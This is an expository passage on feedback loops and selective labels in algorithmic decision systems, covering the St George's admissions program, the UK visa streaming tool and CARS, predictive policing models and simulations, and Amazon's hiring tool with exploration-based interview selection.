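Another defense of such programs is that they leave better evidence. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that human discrimination is hard to prove because people may lie about their reasons or not know them. An investigator can rerun a program with one fact changed, which isn't possible with a person's decision. The investigator can also check what data the developers used and what goal they gave the program. Kleinberg and colleagues think this works even if nobody can understand the code by reading it, because an investigator can learn what the program does by running it.

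Collier ran this kind of experiment at St George's when he changed two entries for one applicant and saw the result at once. His earlier survey with Burke had pointed to discrimination across London's medical schools but couldn't prove it, because the survey didn't compare applicants with equal qualifications. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 applicants to all 28 medical schools in the United Kingdom to study the question properly where people made the choices. Such findings can still be disputed. During a national dispute over medical school admissions, The Independent quoted a statement that racial discrimination was a "possible, but not proven" explanation for minority applicants' disadvantage. The schools denied racism and suggested that selectors' training or candidates' performance at interview might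 be the cause.

St George's had no such defense, and in February 1988 the commission found that it had broken the Race Relations Act. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and that St George's was caught only because it had written its biases into a program. That supports what Kleinberg and colleagues say about proving discrimination.

The case also suggests that such proof can be available for years before anyone looks for it. The program was fully in use for about four years before Collier and Burke reported it in late 1986, seven years after the 1979 test. Anyone who operated it could have run Collier's experiment during that time. Collier got the chance only because he walked past an open door while Evans was using the program. He and Burke then took the evidence to an outside body with legal powers. Colleagues ostracized Collier, and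 he was told that he had given up any chance of becoming a professor, although the school eventually made him one.

To secure these benefits, Kleinberg and colleagues call for laws requiring organizations to store a program's components, including its training data, and let investigators test them. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. The St George's case suggests that someone independent of the people who built the system should also examine the records. Discrimination was unusually easy to detect there because the program had an explicit entry for ethnicity. Much recruitment software has no such entry, and changing a single entry may reveal nothing if other facts about the applicant stand in for ethnicity. An investigator would then have to compare results across whole groups, which requires knowing which group each applicant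 belongs to.

The commission recommended that the national application form include a question about racial origin, so that schools could compare the people they accepted with the people who applied. It also recommended that no one person be solely responsible for any stage of selection, and that all staff who use a program find out what it contains. St George's tried to contact people who might have been harmed and offered places to three of them. The program could have denied interviews to up to 60 people a year, or about 240 over its four years of full use.

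## The UK visa streaming tool: refusals counted as evidence for further refusals

From 2015 to August 2020, the Home Office, the British ministry that handles immigration, used a "streaming tool" to rate each visa application red, amber or green for risk before an official decided it. The ratings drew partly on the ministry's own earlier refusals, whereas the earlier program at St George's did not learn from its own selections. In 2018 the ministry dealt with about 3.3 million visa applications.

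The tool scored applicants using past decisions and other records, and it involved no machine learning. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) describes a database that scored various facts about an applicant and turned the scores into a color. David Bolt was then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), an official watchdog. The Home Office never published the tool's full design, so most of what outsiders know comes from Bolt's inspections and the lawsuit that preceded the tool's withdrawal.

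### How a refusal returned to the statistics

An application went through the following steps:

1. The applicant filled in an online form and handed over supporting documents. A junior official entered the details into the tool.
2. The tool scored facts such as nationality, age, occupation, travel history and reason for travel. It also used the past year's data on "immigration harm" by different groups of applicants, which enforcement staff collected worldwide and updated every quarter.
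3. The tool assigned a color. The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that applicants from listed countries automatically got a red rating. An unlisted nationality could still contribute to a red or amber one.
4. An official decided the application, giving red cases extra scrutiny. In 2017, managers at the Croydon office in London expected an official to decide 75 green visit applications a day, but only 25 red ones. Under later rules, an official needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one if nothing adverse had come up.
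5. The decision went into the records. A nationality could get onto the list through a high number of "adverse events," which included overstaying and illegal work but also visa refusals.

The last step mixes outcome labels (overstaying) with decision labels (refusals). A refused applicant never makes the trip, so counting the refusal as an adverse event treats them as if they had travelled and broken the rules.

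Many refusals were wrong. Figures in Bolt's 2020 report show that between April 2016 and September 2018 the Home Office overturned about 26% of the decisions that overseas applicants asked it to review. People with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, so most of those applicants were not typical. But visitors, who made up more than three quarters of all applicants, had no right to this kind of review, so a wrong refusal of a visitor was likely to stay in the statistics.

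### Why a listed nationality could stay listed

Suppose the Home Office lists any nationality with a refusal rate above 20%. (The real criteria were more complicated.) Two countries send equally good applicants, and officials using ordinary checks would refuse 10% of each. Then a gang in one country sells forged bank statements for a year, and that country's refusal rate rises to 25%, so the Home Office puts it on the list.

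The next year the gang has gone, but everyone from that country now gets a red rating. If the rating raises the country's refusal rate by 15 percentage points, the rate is 25% again and the country stays on the list. The other country's rate remains at 10%, so it stays off the list. Officials looking at the records would see a clear difference between the two countries every year, although the red rating is now the only cause of that difference.

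EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications* reports that Chai Patel of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), the charity that challenged the tool, called its bias "self-amplifying." That may be true for unlisted nationalities, if more refusals worsened their scores and worse scores led to more refusals. But a listed nationality already had the worst rating, so in the example the refusal rate doesn't grow after the first year. The problem there is lock-in, because each year's refusals seem to confirm that the country belongs on the list.

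A red rating could also lead to more refusals without prejudicing any official. Suppose 5% of applications in both a red and a green group contain a forged document. Officials get more time to check red applications, so they catch 80% of the forgeries in that group but only 20% in the green group. They refuse 40 of every 1,000 red applicants and 10 of every 1,000 green ones. Every refusal is correct, but in the records forgery looks four times as common in the red group.

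The Home Office also judged the tool partly by whether officials agreed with it. Its guidance said that if staff refined the tool properly, few green applications should end in refusal. In 2018 an internal review found that officials were granting 65% of red applications from India and concluded that the rating criteria "could be tighter." Agreement between officials and the tool was even weaker evidence of the tool's accuracy than it had been at St George's, because officials knew the rating before they decided.

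### What the success rates can show

In the most often quoted figures for the tool, about 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones. If the rating caused the whole gap, officials would refuse about 514 of 1,000 applicants rated red and 5 of 1,000 identical applicants rated green, so about 509 people would lose a visa because of their rating.

These two percentages come from different years, however. The red figure is from a table in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) and covers visit visas decided in Croydon in January and February 2017. The green success rate in that table is 96.36%, so 514 of every 1,000 red applications were refused, compared with 36 of every 1,000 green ones. The 99.5% figure is for African visitors in 2019, when 55% of red applications succeeded, so the refusals per 1,000 were 450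 for red and 5 for green. The gap is large in both years, but smaller than the usual pairing of figures suggests.

The bigger problem is that the two groups of applicants differed. The tool was supposed to separate those who were likely to meet the rules from those who weren't. Someone who had visited Britain before and gone home on time was more likely to get a green rating, and probably also had a stronger case. If the tool worked well, there would have been a large gap between the groups even if officials had never seen the ratings. The Home Office could have measured the effect of the ratings by hiding them from officials in a random sample of cases and comparing the results.

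Even if the rating caused only a tenth of the 2017 gap, it would have led to about 48 extra refusals per 1,000 red applications. Croydon handled 6,421 such applications in those two months, so about 300 people would have been refused because of the rating. Each refusal could then count against their nationality.

### The legal challenge and the withdrawal

JCWI and Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology and the law, filed their case in June 2020. They argued first that the tool discriminated by nationality, which British equality law treats as part of race. The law lets a minister authorize closer scrutiny of some nationalities, but the claimants said the ratings also influenced the decisions themselves. They attributed this to confirmation bias, arguing that an official who sees a red rating gives more weight to evidence against the applicant.

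They also argued that the loop made the tool irrational, which is a separate ground for challenging a government decision. On this argument, the tool rated a nationality as high-risk partly because the Home Office had treated it as high-risk before. Even someone who thinks nationality can be a fair measure of risk could still object to counting the Home Office's own refusals as evidence for further refusals.

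Bolt wrote in the 2017 inspection report that there was a risk of the tool becoming a "de facto decision-making tool." As evidence that the ratings influenced decisions, Foxglove cited the report as saying that this had already happened. The inspection did find some evidence for the concern. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. Managers also had no specific duty to review decisions that matched the rating, so they were more likely to check a red application that an official granted than one that an official wrongly refused. Croydon had only five managers to check more than 3,600 decisions that went against the rating in two months.

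The Home Office rejected this criticism in 2017, saying that officials had to assess every application against the immigration rules, whatever its color, and that a new system of checks included random samples. Bolt's 2020 report partly supported the Home Office. Inspectors were confident that officials did not refuse red applications automatically, and Bolt watched one official grant two of them. The inspectors were less sure that officials considered each green application on its merits, given the daily targets and a success rate close to 100%.

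ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations*, which covers December 2022 to January 2023, quotes a Home Office manager recalling that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue." This was not true of red applications, since officials granted about half of them, but the remark suggests that at least some people in the ministry thought the ratings had influenced decisions.

No court ever ruled on these arguments. On August 3, 2020, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool on August 7 and redesign the process. Computer Weekly's *Home Office drops 'racist' visa algorithm* (2020) quotes their letter, in which they denied that the redesign meant accepting the allegations and said the timing was good because the pandemic had lowered demand for visas. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020),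 published by the claimants' barristers, calls the case the first known successful legal challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system. The challenge succeeded in that the Home Office gave up the tool, but it left open whether such a loop is unlawful.

The software was easy to change. Staff updated it regularly, and temporarily deleting a single question turned some green applications amber. The Home Office stopped using the tool four days after announcing that it would. It was harder to find out whether the refusals were justified, because the Home Office could not know how the people it refused would have behaved.

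### What replaced the tool

The Home Office first switched to an interim system that did not use nationality. By 2021 it was using nationality again, under a new ministerial authorization. The system is now called the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), and it labels applications "complex" or "non-complex" instead of giving them colors.

Refusals can still put a nationality on the new list, but fewer kinds of refusal count. ICIBI reports that a nationality can be listed because of the number of its citizens who claim asylum in Britain, or because of its refusal rate under two immigration rules on false information and deception. A refusal based only on an official's general doubt that a visitor will go home therefore no longer counts towards that rate.

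This weakens the loop but doesn't remove it, because officials find more deception where they look harder. In one week, staff in Croydon found 80 to 100 forgeries among applications that CARS had sent for extra checks, notably more than they found before CARS. Those forgeries were worth catching, but to compare nationalities fairly, the Home Office needs to check a random sample from each one equally thoroughly, including those not on the list.

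The rating now mainly determines who decides the case. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits)* (2023) says junior officials can grant non-complex applications but can't refuse them, and must pass any doubtful case to a more senior colleague. It also tells officials not to base their decisions on the rating, and says CARS uses "basic algorithms" and no machine learning. The published version omits details of what sends an application straight to the complex group.

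Past decisions can also affect the rating through an applicant's travel history. A record of visiting Britain and obeying the visa rules counts in the applicant's favor, but people can build that record only if the Home Office lets them in. Someone it wrongly refused has one less chance to do so.

CARS also uses "risk profiles," combinations of facts that the Home Office links to abuse. ICIBI examined 42 of them. One sent applicants of a particular nationality who applied from a particular place to the complex group because about 6% of similar applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. This profile at least relies on what people did after officials let them in. However, 13 profiles were past their review date, by nearly a year on average, so an old pattern could keep affecting new applicants.

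Staff can create a similar loop without any software. Staff at one office noticed that colleagues often reclassified non-complex applications from certain visa centers as complex. They then began ignoring the CARS rating for those centers and sending new applications straight to senior officials. ICIBI noted that this went against published policy. Inspectors were completely satisfied in 81% of the cases they sampled that the rating had not influenced the decision.

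The Home Office has since extended CARS beyond visitors. Its *Complexity application routing solution family reunion protection* (2025) applies the tool to refugees' relatives from April 2025, and its *Complexity application routing solution* for student visas allows staff to treat nationalities differently where data support it. Better data on what visitors do after they arrive would make the Home Office less dependent on its own refusals. But ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers*, carried out in 2025, found that the Home Office still needed to make its records more accurate, consistent and complete.

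*Visas* (Malhotra, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament in October 2024, stated that neither the streaming tool nor its replacement for visit visas used AI. Other parts of the immigration system now use it. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organization Open Rights Group, lists tools that the Home Office uses or is testing to estimate asylum seekers' ages, summarize interviews and prioritize cases. It describes the case-prioritizing tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, as opaque. According to Open Rights Group's *New report*, officials routinely cite national security when they refuse requests for information about such systems. Without that information, it is hard for outsiders to check whether the Home Office's past decisions influence what these tools recommend.

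## Predictive policing: records that depend on where officers are sent

Place-based predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen next, which helps police departments decide where to patrol. The records depend partly on earlier patrols, because officers write up the offenses they come across and miss those on streets they never visit. The Home Office had a similar problem when it counted its own visa refusals as evidence about a nationality. Police have an advantage over the Home Office because victims also report crimes, including in places officers weren't patrolling.

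Departments mapped crime long before they bought forecasting software. In hot spots policing, they send officers to the places with the most recorded crime. PredPol, for years one of the largest American vendors of forecasting software, offered daily predictions and published its method, which came from models of earthquake aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its predicted crime rate for area r at time t as

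λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μᵣ is the area's usual crime rate, and the sum adds an amount for each past crime, at time tᵢ. Each crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary adds 0.02 expected burglaries a day at first and about half that a week later. The police then patrol the areas with the highest predictions.

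The formula uses recorded incidents, so it can't distinguish an area with more crime from an area where officers looked harder. Ensign and colleagues therefore separate discovered incidents, which officers find where the software sends them (such as a drug deal seen on patrol), from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police (such as a burglary a homeowner phones in). Extra patrols produce more discovered incidents even if crime stays the same. Reports don't depend directly on patrols, so they can serve as an independent signal.

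### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. By this estimate, the rate of drug use varied little across Oakland, but two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighborhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

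Lum and Isaac then counted how often the algorithm would have flagged each square on the map during 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although their estimated rates of drug use were similar. This part of the study had no feedback loop, because flagged squares produced no extra records, so the algorithm was reproducing a pattern already in the police data.

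To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in every flagged square, and they added those extra crimes to the records for later days. The gap in predicted crime rates between flagged squares and the rest of the city then grew wider than it had without the extra crimes. The size of this amplification depends on the 20% figure, which they assumed rather than measured.

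The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, notes that the Oakland study did not use any PredPol predictions. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, relay PredPol's defense that it uses neither drug offenses nor arrests. Lum answered such objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, written for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, explaining that the Oakland data included crime reports as well as arrests and that the study looked at drug crime because health surveys offer an outside check on the police records. Critics also objected that people don't always use drugs at home, where the study's estimates of drug use place them. Lum replied that the feedback result would hold even if those estimates were wrong.

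People who buy drugs have little reason to call the police, so many drug offenses probably enter the records only when officers go looking for them. Because the Oakland study examined drug crime, it shows the loop under conditions that favor it. Its results may not carry over to burglary forecasts, since burglary victims have good reason to call the police.

### An urn model of patrols

Ensign and colleagues analyzed such a loop mathematically in a very simple case, with one officer and two areas, A and B. They used an urn like the one in Pierson's example, with a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same color goes into the urn. Ideally, each area's share of patrols would come to match its share of crime.

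If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols that go to A is a random draw from a beta distribution, Beta(n_A, n_B), where n_A and n_B are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. The probability of ending at a share x is proportional to

x^(n_A − 1) × (1 − x)^(n_B − 1).

If the urn starts with one ball of each color, A's share of patrols is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100%. If it starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, A's share will probably settle within about five points of 60%, although the correct share is 50%. More patrols don't correct this, because officers find the most crime where they patrol most. As in Pierson's example, the initial imbalance is locked in but not amplified. Ensign and colleagues took their starting counts from Oakland, where the area with the most drug incidents had 609 and a randomly chosen area had 7. If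 those two areas had equal crime rates, the urn model would keep sending about 99% of patrols to the first.

The result is more extreme if the rates differ at all. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. B gains records slightly faster, so it gets more patrols, which produce more records. In the long run, B's share of patrols approaches 100%, even though A has 10/21, or 47.6%, of the crime.

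However, if the urn starts with 100 balls of each color, B would need billions of years of daily patrols to reach 90%, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills up. A system that discards old records changes much faster. Ensign and colleagues simulated one by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, using estimated rates of drug use for three areas of Oakland. Over 1,000 simulated days, patrols shifted entirely to the area with the most crime. Its correct share of patrols was 57% when paired with one of the other areas and 61% when paired with the other.

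### How far reports restrain the loop

Now let residents report crimes in both areas every day, wherever the officer is. The department gives reports a weight of w_r and discovered incidents a weight of w_d, and the two weights add up to 1. Reports and discoveries both reflect the true crime rates, λ_A and λ_B. If a share x of patrols goes to A, then A gains w_r λ_A + w_d x λ_A in new records on an average day. The share settles at the point where A's portion of the new records equals x. When B has the higher crime rate, that point is

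x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ],

where λ* is A's true share of crime and

κ = w_r(λ_A + λ_B) / [w_d(λ_B − λ_A)].

A high κ means that reports are weighted heavily relative to the gap in what patrols discover. With rates of 10% and 11% and half the weight on reports, κ is (0.5 × 0.21) / (0.5 × 0.01), or 21. A's share of patrols is then 11 − √(121 − 10), or 46.4%, only about one point too low. With 5% of the weight on reports, κ falls to about 1.105, and A's share is 1.053 − √(1.108 − 0.526), or about 29%.

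| Weight on reports | A's long-run share of patrols | Shortfall from 47.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 47.6 points |
| 5% | 29.0% | 18.6 points |
| 20% | 43.0% | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 46.4% | 1.2 points |
| 100% | 47.6% | none |

A modest independent signal therefore removes most of the error in this example. As Ensign and colleagues stress, some distortion remains unless the department ignores discovered incidents altogether, and it grows when the areas differ more. This matters because forecasts are most useful when areas differ. With rates of 10% and 20% and equal weights, A would get 26.8% of patrols instead of the correct 33.3%. Even this error is small compared with the result without reports, where one area eventually gets all the patrols. For the two busiest areas in the Oakland data, the formula with equal weights gives the busier one about 60% of patrols, when 57% would be correct.

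The share of crime records that come from reports rather than from officers depends largely on the type of crime. Burglary records come mostly from victims, while drug possession records come mostly from officers. If a department combines the two in one forecast, where it has sent patrols will influence where it looks for burglars.

### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that leaves the forecasting software alone and changes only the data that go into it. When the officer finds a crime, a second draw from the urn decides whether to record it. The incident goes in only if the second ball has a different color from the first. A discovery in A therefore has a probability of 1 − x of entering the records. On any given day, the chances of adding a record are

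A: x × λ_A × (1 − x)

B: (1 − x) × λ_B × x.

Both expressions contain x(1 − x), which cancels in their ratio, so the new records arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates. If 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 go to B, with the same rates of 10% and 11%, officers find 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. The rule keeps a tenth of A's incidents and nine tenths of B's, which leaves 9 and 9.9 on average, a ratio of 10 to 11.

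This throws away about four fifths of the incidents. The department could instead keep them all and divide each count by the area's share of patrols, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 11/0.1 = 110 for B. Survey statisticians use the same method when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. When the data also include residents' reports, Ensign and colleagues discount only the incidents that officers discover and give full weight to the reports, including those from the area that the officer did not visit that day.

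In simulations with the PredPol algorithm, the uncorrected forecasts varied wildly from one run to another and did not settle at the right shares. With the correction, they still fluctuated, but around the right shares. The simulations and the proof assume that a patrol finds crime at the true rate in either area. If officers in A stop and search pedestrians while officers in B stay in their cars, the correction accounts for the number of visits but not for the difference in what officers do. The department also has to know where its officers actually went. An area that no one visits produces no discoveries to adjust, so the department has to send some patrols to every area, which is a form of exploration.

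### The Los Angeles trial

The best-known field evidence on racial bias comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which analyzed arrests from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map from either the forecasting algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random, and did not know which. The map showed 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square, which officers patrolled when they had time. The forecasts used reported crimes and covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

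The racial makeup of arrests hardly differed between analyst days and algorithm days. In the Southwest division, 66% of the people arrested on analyst days were Black, compared with 67% on algorithm days. Across the three divisions, differences as large as those in the trial would arise by chance about 70% of the time if the algorithm had no effect.

Inside the target boxes, officers made about twice as many arrests on algorithm days, 326 compared with 169 after adjusting for the number of days. The algorithm's boxes also contained more reported crime, and arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. Brantingham and colleagues conclude that the extra arrests reflect better forecasts. The racial makeup of arrests inside the boxes did not differ significantly, but the trial had too few arrests to tell whether a rise in the Black share in Southwest,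 from 70% to 76%, was due to chance.

This evidence counts against the claim that switching from analysts to an algorithm makes arrests more biased, at least for these crimes, but it doesn't show that either method was fair. If both sent officers disproportionately to Black neighborhoods, the comparison would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues say their analysis can't determine whether arrests in general were biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

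The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same divisions, so an incident that officers recorded on one kind of day could influence the forecasts for both, and any loop would have affected both sides of the comparison alike. Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version that Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and served as directors. That is a good reason for an independent replication, but not for dismissing the results of a randomized trial.

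Defenders of these systems also argue that patrols are meant to deter crime rather than find it. Akpinar and colleagues cite a randomized trial in Pittsburgh in which officers made only four arrests during 20,000 hot spot patrols. Such a program adds few arrests to its own records. If patrols do prevent crime, they may even reverse the feedback loop, since a heavily patrolled area would produce fewer reports and then lose patrols.

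*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore to examine longer-term effects. It compared PredPol's method with two simpler hot spot maps, one using a month of records and the other at least a year. PredPol's method detected the most crime on average in seven of eight scenarios, and in most of the eight it also had the smallest gaps between Black and White neighborhoods. But its patrols became less evenly spread across neighborhoods over time in all eight scenarios. The same happened in six scenarios with the one-month map and three with the longer one. A department that replaces forecasting software with a simple map of recent crimes may therefore still have a feedback loop.

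The direction of the bias in Semsar and colleagues' simulation depended on which crimes they included. PredPol's patrols shifted toward Black neighborhoods when the data covered only aggravated assaults, but toward White neighborhoods in most scenarios when it covered all types of crime. The simulation assumes the city's records include every crime, and it leaves out deterrence, so it can't show what patrols in Baltimore would really do.

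### Why victim reports are not neutral

Training a model on victims' reports keeps patrols from determining the forecast, but the reports are an accurate guide to crime only if victims in different places are equally likely to report it. Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when reporting rates differ. They used a 2014 survey in which about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, said whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13% in one district to 33% in others.

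They generated six years of artificial crime data from these figures, trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes alone, and had it pick 50 hot spots a day. In Usaquén, where only 13% of victims reported, the model picked on average 20.4% of the true number of hot spots, even though the district had the city's highest victimization rate. In Kennedy, where 28% reported, it picked 126.1% of the true number. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot.

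This simulation had no feedback, so the model only reproduced a bias in the reports. Together with the urn model, the result shows that a signal independent of patrols can prevent a feedback loop and still be biased. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but 13% of victims report it in one and 28% in the other. A department that allocates patrols solely in proportion to victim reports has no feedback loop, but it sends the first district only 13/41 of its patrols, or about 32%, when it should send half.

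Dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate gave better district totals but did not reliably identify the right squares within a district, because unreported crimes have no recorded location. Few cities have reporting rates for each district. Patrols may also affect reporting. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research finding that residents report more when they see the police as just and legitimate. If aggressive patrols damage that trust, reports will fall where police are most active, and the reporting data will depend partly on the department's own conduct.

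Police officers often fail to correct for differences in how much crime gets reported. González, De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, tested 182 captains in Colombia's national police, who often decide where to send patrols. The captains saw the number of reports from two fictional neighborhoods, could look up the reporting rates, and had to say which neighborhood had more crime. For example, 120 reports at a 75% reporting rate mean 160 crimes, while 100 reports at a 50% rate mean 200. The captains were right 77% of the time when the raw counts pointed to the correct answer, but only 41% when they had to adjust for reporting. More than a third chose not to look at the reporting rates, even though the information was free.

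In another version of the task, choosing a place raised its reporting rate in the next round. Without any software involved, 37% of the captains in this version fell into a self-reinforcing pattern of overestimating crime in one place. González and colleagues also gave captains advice from an algorithm that adjusted for reporting rates. The advice did not help on average, because the captains who ignored reporting rates also overrode the algorithm. Correcting the data therefore may not change where patrols go if commanders still trust the raw counts.

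### Systems and bans in 2025 and 2026

Some of the early place-based programs have ended. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. But the United States has no national ban, and federal agencies now use systems that flag individual drivers.

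*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol program that analyzes license plate reader records and flags vehicles with suspicious driving patterns so that officers can pull them over. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quotes a September 2026 investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that Border Patrol units also analyze people's financial activity and pass the results to local police. Those officers then stop drivers whom no one suspects of a specific crime. If Border Patrol trains its models on the results of these stops, it will have a selective labels problem, because it has no such results for drivers who weren't stopped.

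British police also forecast where crime will happen, who will commit it and who the victims might be, according to *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a campaign page from the civil liberties group Liberty. Liberty wants binding rules on the data that police can use, independent testing before deployment, and a regulator to enforce both. Amnesty International went further in June 2026 and called for a ban on AI risk profiling, as Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026) reports.

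Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Because the ban covers predictions about individuals, it generally does not apply to place-based forecasting, even when a department trains the model on incidents its own patrols discovered.

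## Hiring software that learns only from the people a firm selected

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software that scored job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project, describes 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. They penalized résumés containing the word "women's," as in "women's chess club captain," and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. They also favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured," which male engineers used more often.

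Amazon noticed the problem by 2015 and made the programs neutral to those terms, but the models could still have used other stand-ins for gender. The models also recommended unqualified people, almost at random, and the company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

Dastin's report shows that Amazon's tool reproduced a pattern in old records, but not that it entrenched that pattern. People often cite the case as proof that hiring software makes bias permanent, and Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* uses it to show how AI can "encode and entrench existing human biases." According to Dastin's sources, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin also does not report that Amazon trained the tool on people it had hired because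 of the rankings, which a runaway loop would require. The company caught the problem early and gave up the project.

### What a firm never learns about the people it rejects

A firm that did rely on such a tool would struggle to find out which good applicants it was rejecting. The selective labels problem is severe in hiring because firms reject most applicants before meeting them. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025, Review of Economic Studies) examined 88,666 applications to a large American company. Of every 1,000 applicants, the company interviewed about 54, made offers to 11 and hired 6. It never learned how the other 946 would have done in an interview, or how the 994 it didn't hire would have done in the job.

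Developers can handle these gaps in several ways. One common approach is to predict the recruiter's decision, which means training on decision labels. Another is to predict who gets hired but count everyone the firm didn't interview as a failure. A third, which Li and colleagues used, is to predict who gets hired using only the applicants who were interviewed. Suppose recruiters interview 10 of 1,000 applicants from a little-known college, and the firm hires 3 of them. A model that counts the other 990 as failures puts a graduate's chance of success at 0.3%, which mostly reflects the recruiters' reluctance to interview them. A model that uses only the interviews puts it at 30%. That estimate is based on very few people and may be too high if recruiters picked the best ten, but it at least reflects what happened when the firm took a closer look.

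### Three ways of choosing whom to interview

The company was a Fortune 500 firm hiring for jobs in areas such as data science and financial analysis. Its recruiters chose whom to interview using only the information applicants submitted online. Li and colleagues trained their algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, then used them to select from 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. Each algorithm selected as many people to interview as the recruiters had. It predicted each applicant's "hiring potential," the chance that an applicant who was interviewed would receive an offer and accept it.

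The simplest algorithm, static supervised learning, learned once from past interviews and never changed. It appears only in the first version of *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020). The second algorithm, updated supervised learning, revised its predictions with new results after every 100 applicants. But it always chose the applicants it rated highest, so it learned about others only by accident.

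The third algorithm used an upper confidence bound (UCB), a method that adds a bonus for uncertainty. It comes from research on bandit problems, in which a gambler facing several slot machines must decide how often to play the best one so far and how often to try the others. The algorithm's score for an applicant with characteristics X is

score = Ê[Y | X] + α √[(X − X̄)′ V⁻¹ (X − X̄)].

Ê[Y | X] is the predicted chance of being hired, and the rest of the formula is the exploration bonus. X̄ is the average applicant, and V measures how much the people in the training data vary on each characteristic. The bonus is therefore large for someone who differs from the average in ways the data rarely cover. The weight α is 1.96, the standard value for a 95% confidence interval, so the score is roughly the highest chance of being hired that is consistent with the data.

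Suppose the only fact on file is whether an applicant studied theater, and that 100 of the 10,000 people in the training data did. The bonus is then about 0.20 for a theater graduate and close to zero for anyone else. A theater graduate with a predicted chance of 15% scores 0.35 and ranks above another applicant with a predicted chance of 30%. After the firm has interviewed 300 more theater graduates, the bonus falls to about 0.10. If the prediction is still 15%, the theater graduate now scores 0.25 and ranks below the other applicant. If the interviews went well, the prediction will have risen, and theater graduates will no longer need the bonus.

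The rule gives no group priority as such. Its inputs included race and gender, but Li and colleagues reported in 2020 that work history accounted for more of the variation in bonuses than demographics did. The results still differed greatly by race. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants.

| Who chose the interviewees | Share hired (2020 version) | Black or Hispanic (2020 version) | Share hired (2025 version) | Black or Hispanic (2025 version) |
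|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 10% | 10% | 9.4% |
| Static supervised learning | 15% | about 2% | not tested | not tested |
| Updated supervised learning | 30% | about 5% | 32% | 4.2% |
| UCB | 25% | 23% | 27% | 24.3% |

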